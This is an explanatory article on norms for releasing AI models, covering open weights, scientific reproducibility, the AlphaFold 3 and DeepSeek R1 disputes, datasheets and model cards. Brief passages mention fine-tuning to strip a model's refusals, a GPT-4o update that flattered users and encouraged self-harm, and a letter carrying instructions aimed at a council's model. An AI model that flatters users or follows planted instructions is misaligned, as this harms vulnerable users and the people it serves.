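# Release norms for AI models: how the conventions of scientific publishing were applied to trained models

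## How AI researchers came to share trained models like scientific papers

Release norms for AI models are shared expectations about whether, when and in what form developers should let other people use their models. Most come from scientific publishing and have no legal force. For years the people who built the most advanced models were researchers writing papers, and they treated the model as part of the paper, to be shared promptly so that colleagues could check the result and build on it. Since 2019 some researchers and companies have tried to adapt that practice to models that could also help someone do harm. The practice fits these models awkwardly because a paper explains how something works, while anyone with a copy of a model can use it immediately.

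### Models and weights

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training rather than chosen by hand. The program is usually a neural network, which consists of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. The numbers, called weights, represent the strengths of these connections. To train a language model, developers run software that feeds the network a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares the network's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned about grammar, facts and style.

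A trained model is an ordinary set of computer files containing code that defines the network's structure and a very long list of numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte each and 810 at two. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running the one-byte version takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. They conclude that release and access are different, since a university group may be free to download a model that it cannot afford to run. But people can rent the processors by the hour, and a small version of DeepSeek's R1 model, with 8 billion weights, runs on a personal computer.

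Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading model, but a copy costs next to nothing. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour, for a small part of the original cost. Hospitals do this to adapt a model to medical notes, and others do it to remove a model's trained refusals. Copies are also hard to recall. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people find models, can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere. The report adds that a developer who fixes a flaw cannot make anyone install the fix. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, note that the developer also can no longer see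 who is using the model or for what. Copies can spread even when the developer restricts access. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes how Meta at first gave the weights of its original LLaMA model only to people who applied for them, but they leaked to the public on 3 March 2023.

### Papers first, then code, data and weights

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover all of machine learning, while others cover one branch, such as CVPR for computer vision. Authors submit a paper of about eight pages, other researchers review it, and the conference posts the accepted papers on its website. Many authors also upload the paper to arXiv, a public archive of preprints (papers that authors circulate without waiting for reviewers), which the conferences tolerate. Researchers across the field can then read a result before anyone has reviewed it.

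A typical paper reports that a change to the training method or the network's design makes a model score better on standard tests. A sceptical reader will want to repeat the experiment, which requires the authors' code and data. If the model is small, the reader can run the code, get a very similar model and test it. Training a large model can take weeks and cost many thousands of dollars, and hardly anyone will pay that to check somebody else's results. If the authors share the weights, the reader can skip the training and test the same model that they tested. The reader can also study more than the model's answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that a researcher with the weights and the code to run them can compute the probability that a model assigns to every possible next word, for any input.

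The expectation to share weights was therefore strongest for the largest models, because they were the hardest to retrain. Outsiders also had the most difficulty getting those models' abilities any other way, so the scientific reason for sharing weights and the reason for worrying about it both grow with model size.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, describes how the custom worked. Authors uploaded code and weights to GitHub and linked to them from the paper, and reviewers viewed papers with such links favorably. NeurIPS told authors in 2021 that including the code was "best practice". Researchers who had made their own dataset were supposed to share that too, though Google and Facebook kept some datasets in-house and still published results from them.

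Shevlane based this account on 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most lasting about an hour, and on thousands of tweets and many public documents. He spoke to AI researchers in universities and companies and to people trying new ways of releasing models. The sample was not random, because he met some interviewees at conferences and found others by writing to authors in bulk. Most of those he wrote to never answered, and he suspects that the ones who did cared more than average about risk or publishing. Some interviewees also seemed to him defensive, as if talking to a journalist. The interviews are good evidence of how the custom worked and what people said in its favour, but not of how many researchers held any given view.

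This arrangement included no check for risks to society. Reviewers asked whether a model performed as well as its authors claimed and whether they had cited the relevant earlier work, but not who might use the model or for what. (NeurIPS began to review papers on ethical grounds only in 2020.) Uploads to GitHub were not reviewed at all. Shevlane attributes this to the structure of the field. Capabilities accumulate over thousands of short papers, so it is hard to attribute any one of them to a single paper, and authors who give their work away need never learn how it was used. He thinks openness has helped researchers avoid responsibility. It may have had that effect, but the custom made sense as long as researchers were sharing descriptions, or models too weak for anyone to misuse.

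### How a norm governs without law

Most researchers went along with this even though none of it was compulsory. To explain how such an arrangement holds, Shevlane borrows the idea of a "knowledge-control regime" from Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist of science who followed the Human Genome Project from the late 1980s until 2003. A knowledge-control regime sorts people and things into categories (author, reader, reviewer, dataset) and thereby assigns entitlements and burdens over knowledge. Some regimes, such as patents and military secrecy, rest on law, while others rest on agreement or habit. *Reordering life*, Garcia Sancho Sanchez's (2018) review of Hilgartner's book, gives the example of gene sequences. Under the Bermuda Principles of 1996, laboratories released sequences to the public immediately. The Fort Lauderdale Agreement of 2003 kept the data open but also gave the laboratory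 that contributed a sequence the first right to publish on it.

The analysis goes back to the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld. In his scheme, when one person has a right, someone else has a duty, and when one person is free to do something, others have no right to prevent it. In AI publishing, readers have something like a right to see how the authors got their result, and the authors have a matching duty to show them. Readers are also free to use what they find, and the authors can demand a citation but have no right to stop them. Authors who dislike how others use their work have to seek a remedy elsewhere, such as in a patent.

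Reviewers enforce the duty to share by favouring papers that come with code. Much of the remaining pressure comes from reputation, because a paper at a major conference brings status. Employers also ask for first-author papers at named conferences in job advertisements, and company laboratories consider publication records when deciding promotions. These pressures control researchers fairly loosely, and Google and Facebook, for example, have left datasets unshared. They are also hard to redirect, because the groups able to build a given model are spread over many universities and companies and have no obligations to one another. A laboratory that holds a model back therefore depends on all the others not to publish something similar.

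Commercial interest has since both weakened and strengthened the custom of sharing models. Starting with GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights and training methods secret, and no rule of the field prevented them. But according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the number of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, has grown faster than the number of closed ones since 2023.

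### Physicists in 1940, virologists in 2012

Other sciences had already faced the question of whether to publish dangerous results. In early 1939, physicists in New York and Paris were testing whether a uranium nucleus gives off neutrons when it splits, since enough neutrons would make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted every laboratory outside the dictatorships to keep its results secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) shows that he nearly succeeded. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but that the journals delay printing them while manuscripts circulated among cooperating laboratories. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, did not. He had little sympathy with secrecy and doubted that everyone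 would keep to the pact, and his team might lose its funding for nuclear power research if others published first. In April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, records that publication then continued freely for about another year. The war changed this. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee had complete control of what American journals printed on fission. Weart stresses that physicists did this "with no government participation". When Szilard had turned to the government's uranium committee for help that April,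 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

The restraint may well have mattered. Shortly before Breit's committee began work, Enrico Fermi had reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used to build a reactor. German physicists got the figure wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

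Governments played a larger part in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*, on mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. More than half of the few people known to have caught H5N1 had died. US officials referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research open to misuse. The board had no legal authority over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, but it recommended that they publish the papers without the details that would help someone make the virus.

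In March 2012, after the authors had revised both papers, the board changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Judging by NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members disagreed mainly about the facts. The majority thought the mutations did not produce a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and that health agencies could use the data to watch for a natural outbreak. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would be directly and immediately useful to an attacker, and doubted the agencies would gain much in the near term.

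Fouchier still could not publish, because the Dutch government required an export licence for the paper. He applied for one under protest, having earlier vowed to publish without one, and a minister granted it on 27 April 2012, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). A court ruled that the government was entitled to require the licence, but an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in 2015, which left the question unclear, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

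In 1940, physicists and editors decided what to publish. In the 2012 virology case, the decision in the United States rested on advice that the journals could have ignored, while in the Netherlands a minister made the final decision. Shevlane found no state involvement in decisions about publishing AI research up to 2021, so in this respect the field was closer to physics in 1940 than to virology in 2012.

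Both cases are limited as precedents for AI models because they were about withholding information. A German physicist who read Fermi's figure would still have had to build a reactor, and a terrorist with the list of mutations would still have needed a laboratory and the skill to work in it. Someone who downloads a model needs only a computer, though sometimes an expensive one. But an AI developer can publish the paper and withhold the weights, which is a cleaner separation than the virologists achieved by cutting details from a text.

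### From private to fully open

NSABB also complained that it had no option to recommend between publishing and withholding. It saw a pressing need for a way to share sensitive details with people who had a legitimate use for them, but none existed. AI developers do have intermediate options. The table takes its levels and examples from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with two levels merged. Most of the examples are from 2025.

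| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Read about the model, if the developer publishes a paper | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted, through an application | Use the model on a website or in an app | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Hosted, through a programming interface | Send it requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Also adjust its behaviour, on the provider's computers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
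| Open-weight | Download, run, alter and copy the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Fully open | Also study the training code and data, and retrain the model | BLOOM (BigScience), with some limits on use |

The big step is from hosted access to open weights, because a provider can restrict or end hosted access at any time but can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Kembery and colleagues point out that developers can also give auditors or a government institute far more access than they give the public.

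People often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that the term "open-weight" implies nothing about the training data, the training code or the terms of the licence. Meta, for example, publishes Llama's weights under a restrictive licence and without the training code. A developer who releases only the weights gives up all control over the model, since the weights are all anyone needs to misuse it, but scientists also need the training data and code to check how it came to behave as it does.

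People take four main positions on how far along this range a developer should go. Supporters of open release hold that outsiders must be able to examine and test a model themselves, and that this usually means publishing the weights. Supporters of documentation want every release, open or hosted, to come with a standard account of what the model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Supporters of staged release would begin with weaker versions or fewer users and widen access as evidence comes in, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. They draw on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a security flaw before telling the public. Supporters of structured access would keep the weights on the provider's computers and let people use the model remotely, with limits on who can use it, what they can do with it and whether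 they can change it.

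## The case for open release: models must be available for others to check

Supporters of open release hold trained models to the same rule as other scientific results, that nobody should have to take the authors' word for them. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, argued that science advances only when "independent researchers" can examine a study's results, reproduce them and build on them. HealthExec quoted one of the signatories, the Harvard biostatistician John Quackenbush, as saying that in AI this requires that "the models, software code and data are available for independent validation". They consider a written description inadequate because small details of the code can change the results a great deal.

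Outsiders also find faults that developers miss, because they try a model on material that the developers did not. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech-to-text model, made up phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of transcriptions, and that 38% of these inventions contained something harmful, such as violence or a false claim of authority. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this finding along with the models that researchers rushed out during the pandemic to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Models with some of the best scores often relied on peculiarities of the hospital that took the image, such as medical devices in the picture. Anyone who can use Whisper and listen to the recording can notice an invented sentence, but working out which part of an X-ray a model relies on is much easier with the weights,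 because many standard methods trace the answer back through the network's calculations.

Supporters also worry that if only the company that built a model can run experiments on it, that company decides which questions outsiders may ask, how many, and for how long. In the May 2024 open letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues warned that universities could no longer afford to train models, which left much research and many potential breakthroughs "in the hands of for-profit companies". With downloadable weights, a university group can study and adapt a model it could never have trained, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw it. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) list independence from a single supplier among the benefits of openness, but concede that hardware costs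 still give rich laboratories an advantage.

Scientists rely heavily on open weights. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, tracked 1,629 general-purpose models through about 522,000 papers that cited them. Of the models scientists had used since 2019, 78% were open-weight. Scientists altered the model in 40% of cases when it was open and 18% when it was closed. This is good evidence that openness is useful to science, but weaker evidence for releasing the largest models. Image models made up 62% of use, and nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights. Scientists' use of closed models also grew faster from 2020 to 2023, by 423% a year compared with 24% for open ones, though from a lower base.

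### What it takes to reproduce a result

"Reproducing" a result on a trained model can mean two things. A reader can repeat the developers' test on their weights, which shows whether that model achieves the reported score. Or the reader can train a new model by the same method and test that, which shows whether the method works or the developers were lucky with one run.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with open weights in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. To check this score, a reader needs the weights, the code that runs them, and the same problems posed in the same words. The wording can affect the score. For several other tests, DeepSeek's researchers removed the worked examples that normally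 come before each question, because they thought the examples might lower R1's score.

Chance also affects the score. The software that runs a language model usually picks each next word at random, favoring words the model rates as more likely, so the same model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Always picking the most likely word would remove the randomness, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it made R1 repeat itself more and made scores vary widely between versions saved at different points in training. Instead, they had R1 answer each AIME problem 64 times and averaged the results. They also reported the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely words. A reader who uses another temperature, or takes only one answer per problem, may get a different score even if nobody made a mistake. To get exactly the same answers, the reader would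 also need the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices.

The reader then has to mark the answers in the same way. This is easy in mathematics, but some tests ask for open-ended writing. On two of these, the DeepSeek-AI team used GPT-4 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, as the judge. Those tests can be repeated exactly only if OpenAI still offers that version. Comparisons with closed models have a similar weakness. OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2% on the AIME, just below R1, but DeepSeek's researchers took that figure from OpenAI's own reports because they had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China.

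Retraining takes much more, because the reader needs the training data, the code that cleaned it, the code that trained the model, and the hyperparameters, which are the settings chosen before training. An important one is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Random seeds matter too, since training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. Even with everything the same, tiny rounding differences can make two runs on many processors diverge, so the reader should expect similar scores but not identical weights.

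The reader also needs the computing power. The DeepSeek-AI team put the cost of turning their base model into R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 processor-hours at $2 each. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the base model had cost about $6 million, compared with the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost. Few readers can spend $6 million to check a paper, so as training costs rose, the weights became the part of a release that most readers could use. Trišović and colleagues found that in 2015 the average model in scientific use was 5.4 times larger than the average model that developers were building, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one that scientists used.

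### What open weights leave out

Some important questions about a score can't be answered from the weights alone. Test problems circulate on the web, so a model's training data may include them, along with their solutions. To prevent this, the DeepSeek-AI team deleted any training text that shared a run of ten words or word fragments with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts. The team acknowledged that the filter misses paraphrases, so R1 may have been trained on reworded versions of tests published before 2024. A reader can download R1, repeat one of these tests, get the reported score, and still not know whether R1 worked out the answers or had memorized them. Testing R1 on new problems helps, but to settle the question for the old ones, the reader would have to search the training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

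In ordinary software, "open source" means that people can get the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Basdevant and colleagues point out that it is unclear what corresponds to source code in a trained model. People who want to adapt a model usually start from its weights, but the weights come from training on data, and nobody can remove a fact from them as simply as a programmer deletes a line of code. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released its Open Source AI Definition. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data themselves, since developers often have no right to share them.

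That compromise lets a hospital's model qualify even if the patients' scans stay private. But a model can also meet the definition when outsiders can't search all of its training data for test questions. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases more than the definition requires. Since 2024 it has released its Olmo language models with their weights, training data, training and testing code, and copies of the weights saved during training. Outsiders can therefore look up what an Olmo model was trained on, see at what point in training it acquired an ability, or train it again with part of the data removed.

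| What an outsider wants to do | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a published test | Yes, while the provider offers that version | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the calculations inside the model | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Alter the model and test it again | Only as the provider allows | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data for test questions | No | No | Yes, if the data themselves are public |
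| Retrain it with one thing changed | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

### Three papers in *Nature*

In three disputes over papers in *Nature*, scientists pressed companies to release more than they had published. In January 2020, *Nature* published a paper by Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, on a model that found breast cancer in mammograms and did better than radiologists in some settings. They released neither the code nor the weights. Haibe-Kains and colleagues checked whether anyone could rebuild the model from the paper's text. The model combined three networks, and for two of them the paper gave neither the learning rate nor the length of training. It also left out the settings for the random changes that Google's researchers made to the training images.

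The critics wrote that the paper, as it stood, was "a promotion of a closed technology", and they asked for the code and the weights. They accepted that hospitals could not publish patients' scans, but wanted the model's predictions and the correct diagnoses released so that others could redo the statistics. They also suggested letting some highly trained independent investigators examine the data that could not be made public.

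In their reply in the same issue, McKinney and colleagues supplied the missing settings and noted that any researcher could apply for the larger of their two datasets. They still withheld the remaining code and the model's weights. They argued that much of the code was already public and that most of the rest only moved data around Google's own computers. They had more serious reasons for withholding the weights. Regulators commonly treat such a model as a medical device, they said, and releasing one without oversight could lead to misuse. Attackers might also be able to extract patient information from the weights. In the same passage they said that medical technology "must remain a sustainable venture", so it is hard to tell how much of the refusal was caution and how much was business. The critics got a fuller description, but outsiders still could not run the model on their own mammograms.

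Many more scientists protested four years later, after *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how they combine with other molecules. DeepMind had made the code and weights of AlphaFold 2 available, and biologists had adapted them to design new proteins. Roland Dunbrack, a reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper, had asked for the code repeatedly and never received it, according to Wankowicz and colleagues, whose letter he signed. They pointed out that the journal's written policies called for authors to make code available to reviewers and readers.

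DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3 on a website but limited each user to ten predictions a day. The site did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims. The protest letter collected more than 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. Explanations for the missing code differed. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* reports that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to point to biosecurity and ethical concerns. DeepMind had said that the website balanced research access against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story quoted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

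DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone can download it for non-commercial use, but only academic scientists can get the weights, and they must apply. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users of a molecular-graphics program that approval took two or three days. AlphaFold 3 is still not an open-weight model in the usual sense, though academics can now test it properly. The protest shows how much pressure the norm can exert without legal force, but a prominent journal did not hold a prominent company to the norm before publication.

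DeepSeek put R1's weights online with a preprint in January 2025, so outsiders had the model months before *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version on 17 September. By then people had downloaded it 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American, which describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek's researchers toned down language that made R1 sound human and added technical details, including the kinds of data they had trained it on and its safety.

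The hardest question in the review was whether R1 had learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models, as people at OpenAI reportedly suspected. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The reviewers could not check this against the data. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested it worked well enough without copying. These attempts did not show what R1 had been trained on, but they supported the claim that mattered most to other researchers, that rewarding a model for correct answers can teach it to reason.

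### How much do open releases include?

Most papers on open models release far less than the full set of materials. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) examined 2,214 papers about compact language models and models adapted from existing ones, using data from May 2026. They found no sign of a release for 32.8% of the papers, and another 31.3% only mentioned a release or had an incomplete one. For 24.3%, they found code or a training recipe but no weights. Another 6.8% came with weights, or with an add-on that modifies another model's weights, and 4.5% provided several kinds of material or a full recipe. Lu and colleagues could match only 5.6% of the papers to the model's own page on Hugging Face.

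These numbers probably make the field look somewhat worse than it is, because the sample includes papers that only evaluated existing models and may have had little to release. But Lu and colleagues recorded what was visible and did not try to run it, so the share of reproducible results may be lower than the share with code.

Code sharing in medical research has improved only slowly since the dispute over Google's mammogram model. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 studies, found that 17.5% shared any of their code, including those that offered it only on request. The figure was 15.8% for studies from 2017 to 2023, which implies 19% for later ones. One might have expected more openness from these studies, since all of them were about showing doctors how a model reaches its conclusions.

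Incomplete releases can still be very useful for safety research if they include the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the most advanced ones. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, did some of this work. Researchers have also studied "induction heads" in GPT-2, whose weights are public. These are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. Biecek and colleagues argue that this finding still helps people understand much later models, whereas the tests that GPT-2 did well on in 2019 are obsolete.

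Researchers also need to alter models to learn how easily others could remove the safeguards. The case for open weights is a little weaker here, because several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite used fine-tuning services that ran on the developers' own computers. But developers control these services and can limit what researchers try. Casper and colleagues also want more openness about methods. Some developers have filtered dangerous material out of their training data, with mixed results, and outsiders struggle to explain why the results vary because model cards often omit how much material was removed.

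### What a successful check leaves open

Reproducing a result shows whether a claim is true, but not what will happen once anyone can use the model. Suppose a developer reports that a model can help people make a dangerous virus, and publishes the weights so that others can check. If independent scientists confirm the claim, the scientific process has worked, but anyone who wants to make the virus also has the model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Reproducing the original results for those generators would have given no reason to predict this.

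Supporters of openness reply that people also discover dangers through scrutiny. Tunstall, in a *Nature* news story that Scientific American reprinted, said that outsiders can hardly judge whether such models are dangerous unless developers make much of their work public. The R1 paper supports his point. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that the company found open-source models particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. The DeepSeek-AI team also tested R1 with and without the separate system that screens answers on DeepSeek's own service. People who run R1 themselves can leave that system out, so the comparison helps them understand the version they have.

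But the peer-reviewed safety results came out eight months after the weights, when DeepSeek could no longer recall the downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues illustrate this problem by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The GPT-4o case also shows that outsiders can find serious faults without the weights, at least when the faults appear in ordinary use.

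The strongest reason for publishing weights may therefore be the argument about power, not the one about checking. Haibe-Kains and colleagues proposed that a few independent investigators examine patient data that hospitals could not publish, and developers could give investigators similar access to unpublished weights. Outsiders could then test claims and look for dangers without everyone getting a copy. This access would do much less for a university or small company that wants to build on the model without asking permission, and somebody would still have to choose the investigators.

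## The case for requiring documentation with every release

Supporters of documentation want a standard written account with every release because users need much the same information whether they download the weights or pay to use the model on a company's website. For example, a hospital needs to know whose records the developer used to test a diagnostic model. The hospital can't learn this by inspecting the weights, and it can usually learn even less about the model through a website.

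Requiring documentation is a smaller demand than requiring openness, because a company can document a model without releasing it. The NTIA, the US government's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, noted in a 2024 report that developers of closed models can also make their work more visible through thorough documentation. Open releases can still fall short of the requirement. DeepSeek, for example, published R1's weights but kept the training data private.

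### Datasheets for datasets

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed documenting the data from which models learn the way electronics manufacturers document components, since a fault in the data can spread through everything developers build on it. Manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They do this because a real component, such as a capacitor, deviates slightly from the ideal, and a deviation that is harmless in one circuit can ruin another. One of the paper's examples was a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women.

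Developers often use a dataset that somebody else collected for another purpose, so a datasheet contains seven groups of questions for the dataset's creators. Under motivation, they explain why they made the dataset and who paid for it, so that readers can spot a funder's interest. Under composition, they describe what it contains, including which groups of people appear and in what proportions, because data that suit one task may be useless for another. Under collection, they explain how they got the data and whether the people it came from or describes knew and agreed. Under preprocessing, they list what they removed or changed, since a later user may need it. For example, text stored only as word counts can't be used to study word order. Under uses, they name tasks that nobody should use the data for. Distribution covers licences and legal restrictions, and maintenance covers who corrects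 errors and how long the creators may keep personal data.

Gebru and colleagues tested these questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which the teams tended to avoid. The researchers moved those questions into the other sections and, after talking to lawyers, replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They also reworded yes-or-no questions. People apparently disclose more when they are not asked to admit wrongdoing. The companies had some reason to be careful, because a datasheet can expose its owner to legal risk.

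"Datasheets for Datasets," by Gebru and colleagues, recommends that dataset creators answer its questions themselves rather than have software do it. Part of the purpose is to make them read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

### Model cards

Documenting the data is not enough, because two models trained on the same data can fail in different ways. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page record for the finished model. Most of the team, which included Gebru, worked at Google. They were mainly concerned that developers reported one average score, which can hide a group for whom the model works badly. They wanted developers to report results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups.

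To explain why combinations matter, they cited a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the factory workers were all men, so counting women and Black people separately hid the company's exclusion of Black women.

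A model card has nine sections. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model with 7 billion weights to summarise letters to a city council and route them to the right department, then publishes the weights as "Clerk-7B". Everything in the right-hand column is invented.

| Section | Problem it addresses | Entry for Clerk-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Users don't know which version they have or whom to ask | Version 2, March 2026. Fine-tuned from a public language model. Free for non-commercial use. Contact address |
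| Intended use | People give a model jobs it was not built for | Helps council staff, who read each letter before acting. Not for deciding claims, and not for languages other than English |
| Factors | Performance varies with people and conditions | Native or non-native speaker; typed or handwritten letter. Age may matter too, but the test letters do not record it |
| Metrics | One kind of score can hide the errors that matter | Share of letters sent to the wrong department |
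| Evaluation data | The test may not resemble real use | 4,000 letters to two councils: 1,000 from non-native speakers, 800 handwritten, 200 both |
| Training data | Gaps in the data become gaps in the model | 60,000 earlier letters to the same councils, not public. Very few concern farming |
| Quantitative analyses | Averages hide groups | Wrong department: 6% overall, 12% for non-native speakers, 12% for handwritten letters, 28% for letters that are both (95% confidence interval 22% to 34%) |
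| Ethical considerations | Developers forget who bears the errors | Letters mention illness and debt. A lost letter can cost someone a benefit |
| Caveats and recommendations | Users take silence for safety | The company ran no tests on letters to rural councils. Staff should route handwritten letters themselves |

A council that saw only the 6% would probably buy the model. Even if it also saw the two figures of 12%, it would not expect the 28%, which is why combinations should be reported.

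Mitchell and colleagues filled in cards for two real models, including Perspective API's "toxicity" classifier, which scores how rude or hostile a comment will seem. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version did much better. They argue that a routine card could have exposed the fault earlier. It may well have, but users had already found the fault when the researchers wrote this card, so the researchers knew which words to test.

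The proposal also had two limits that its defenders sometimes forget. Mitchell's team wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. They also intended the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks, but none of the card's nine sections requires the developer to conduct or describe that review.

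### What the card for Clerk-7B leaves out

Anyone can download Clerk-7B and fine-tune it, perhaps to score how honest benefit claimants sound. The resulting model has different weights, so the 28% no longer describes it. Whoever made it ought to write a new card that readers can trace back to the old one, but often readers can't. Lu and colleagues had experts check 200 records for evidence of which earlier model a new one came from. The experts could establish a single parent in 56 cases, and at least the family of models in 158. The check was meant to calibrate the researchers' own classification, so these are not rates for the whole field, but they show how quickly a model's ancestry gets lost.

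The card also describes a program that produces text for a clerk to read. If a council connects Clerk-7B to its email and payment systems, a mistake may send a letter or stop a payment instead of producing a wrong label that the clerk can correct. Someone could also write to the council with instructions aimed at the model instead of the staff. The risk then depends on the connected systems as much as on the model, and the company that wrote the card never saw those systems.

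A single card also doesn't cover the combined effects of many deployments or releases. If two hundred councils adopt Clerk-7B, a person whose letters it misreads will have the same trouble with every one of them. Fifty developers might each release a model slightly better at writing fraudulent emails than the last. Every card could truthfully report a negligible increase in risk, and nobody would be responsible for reporting the total.

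### From model cards to system cards

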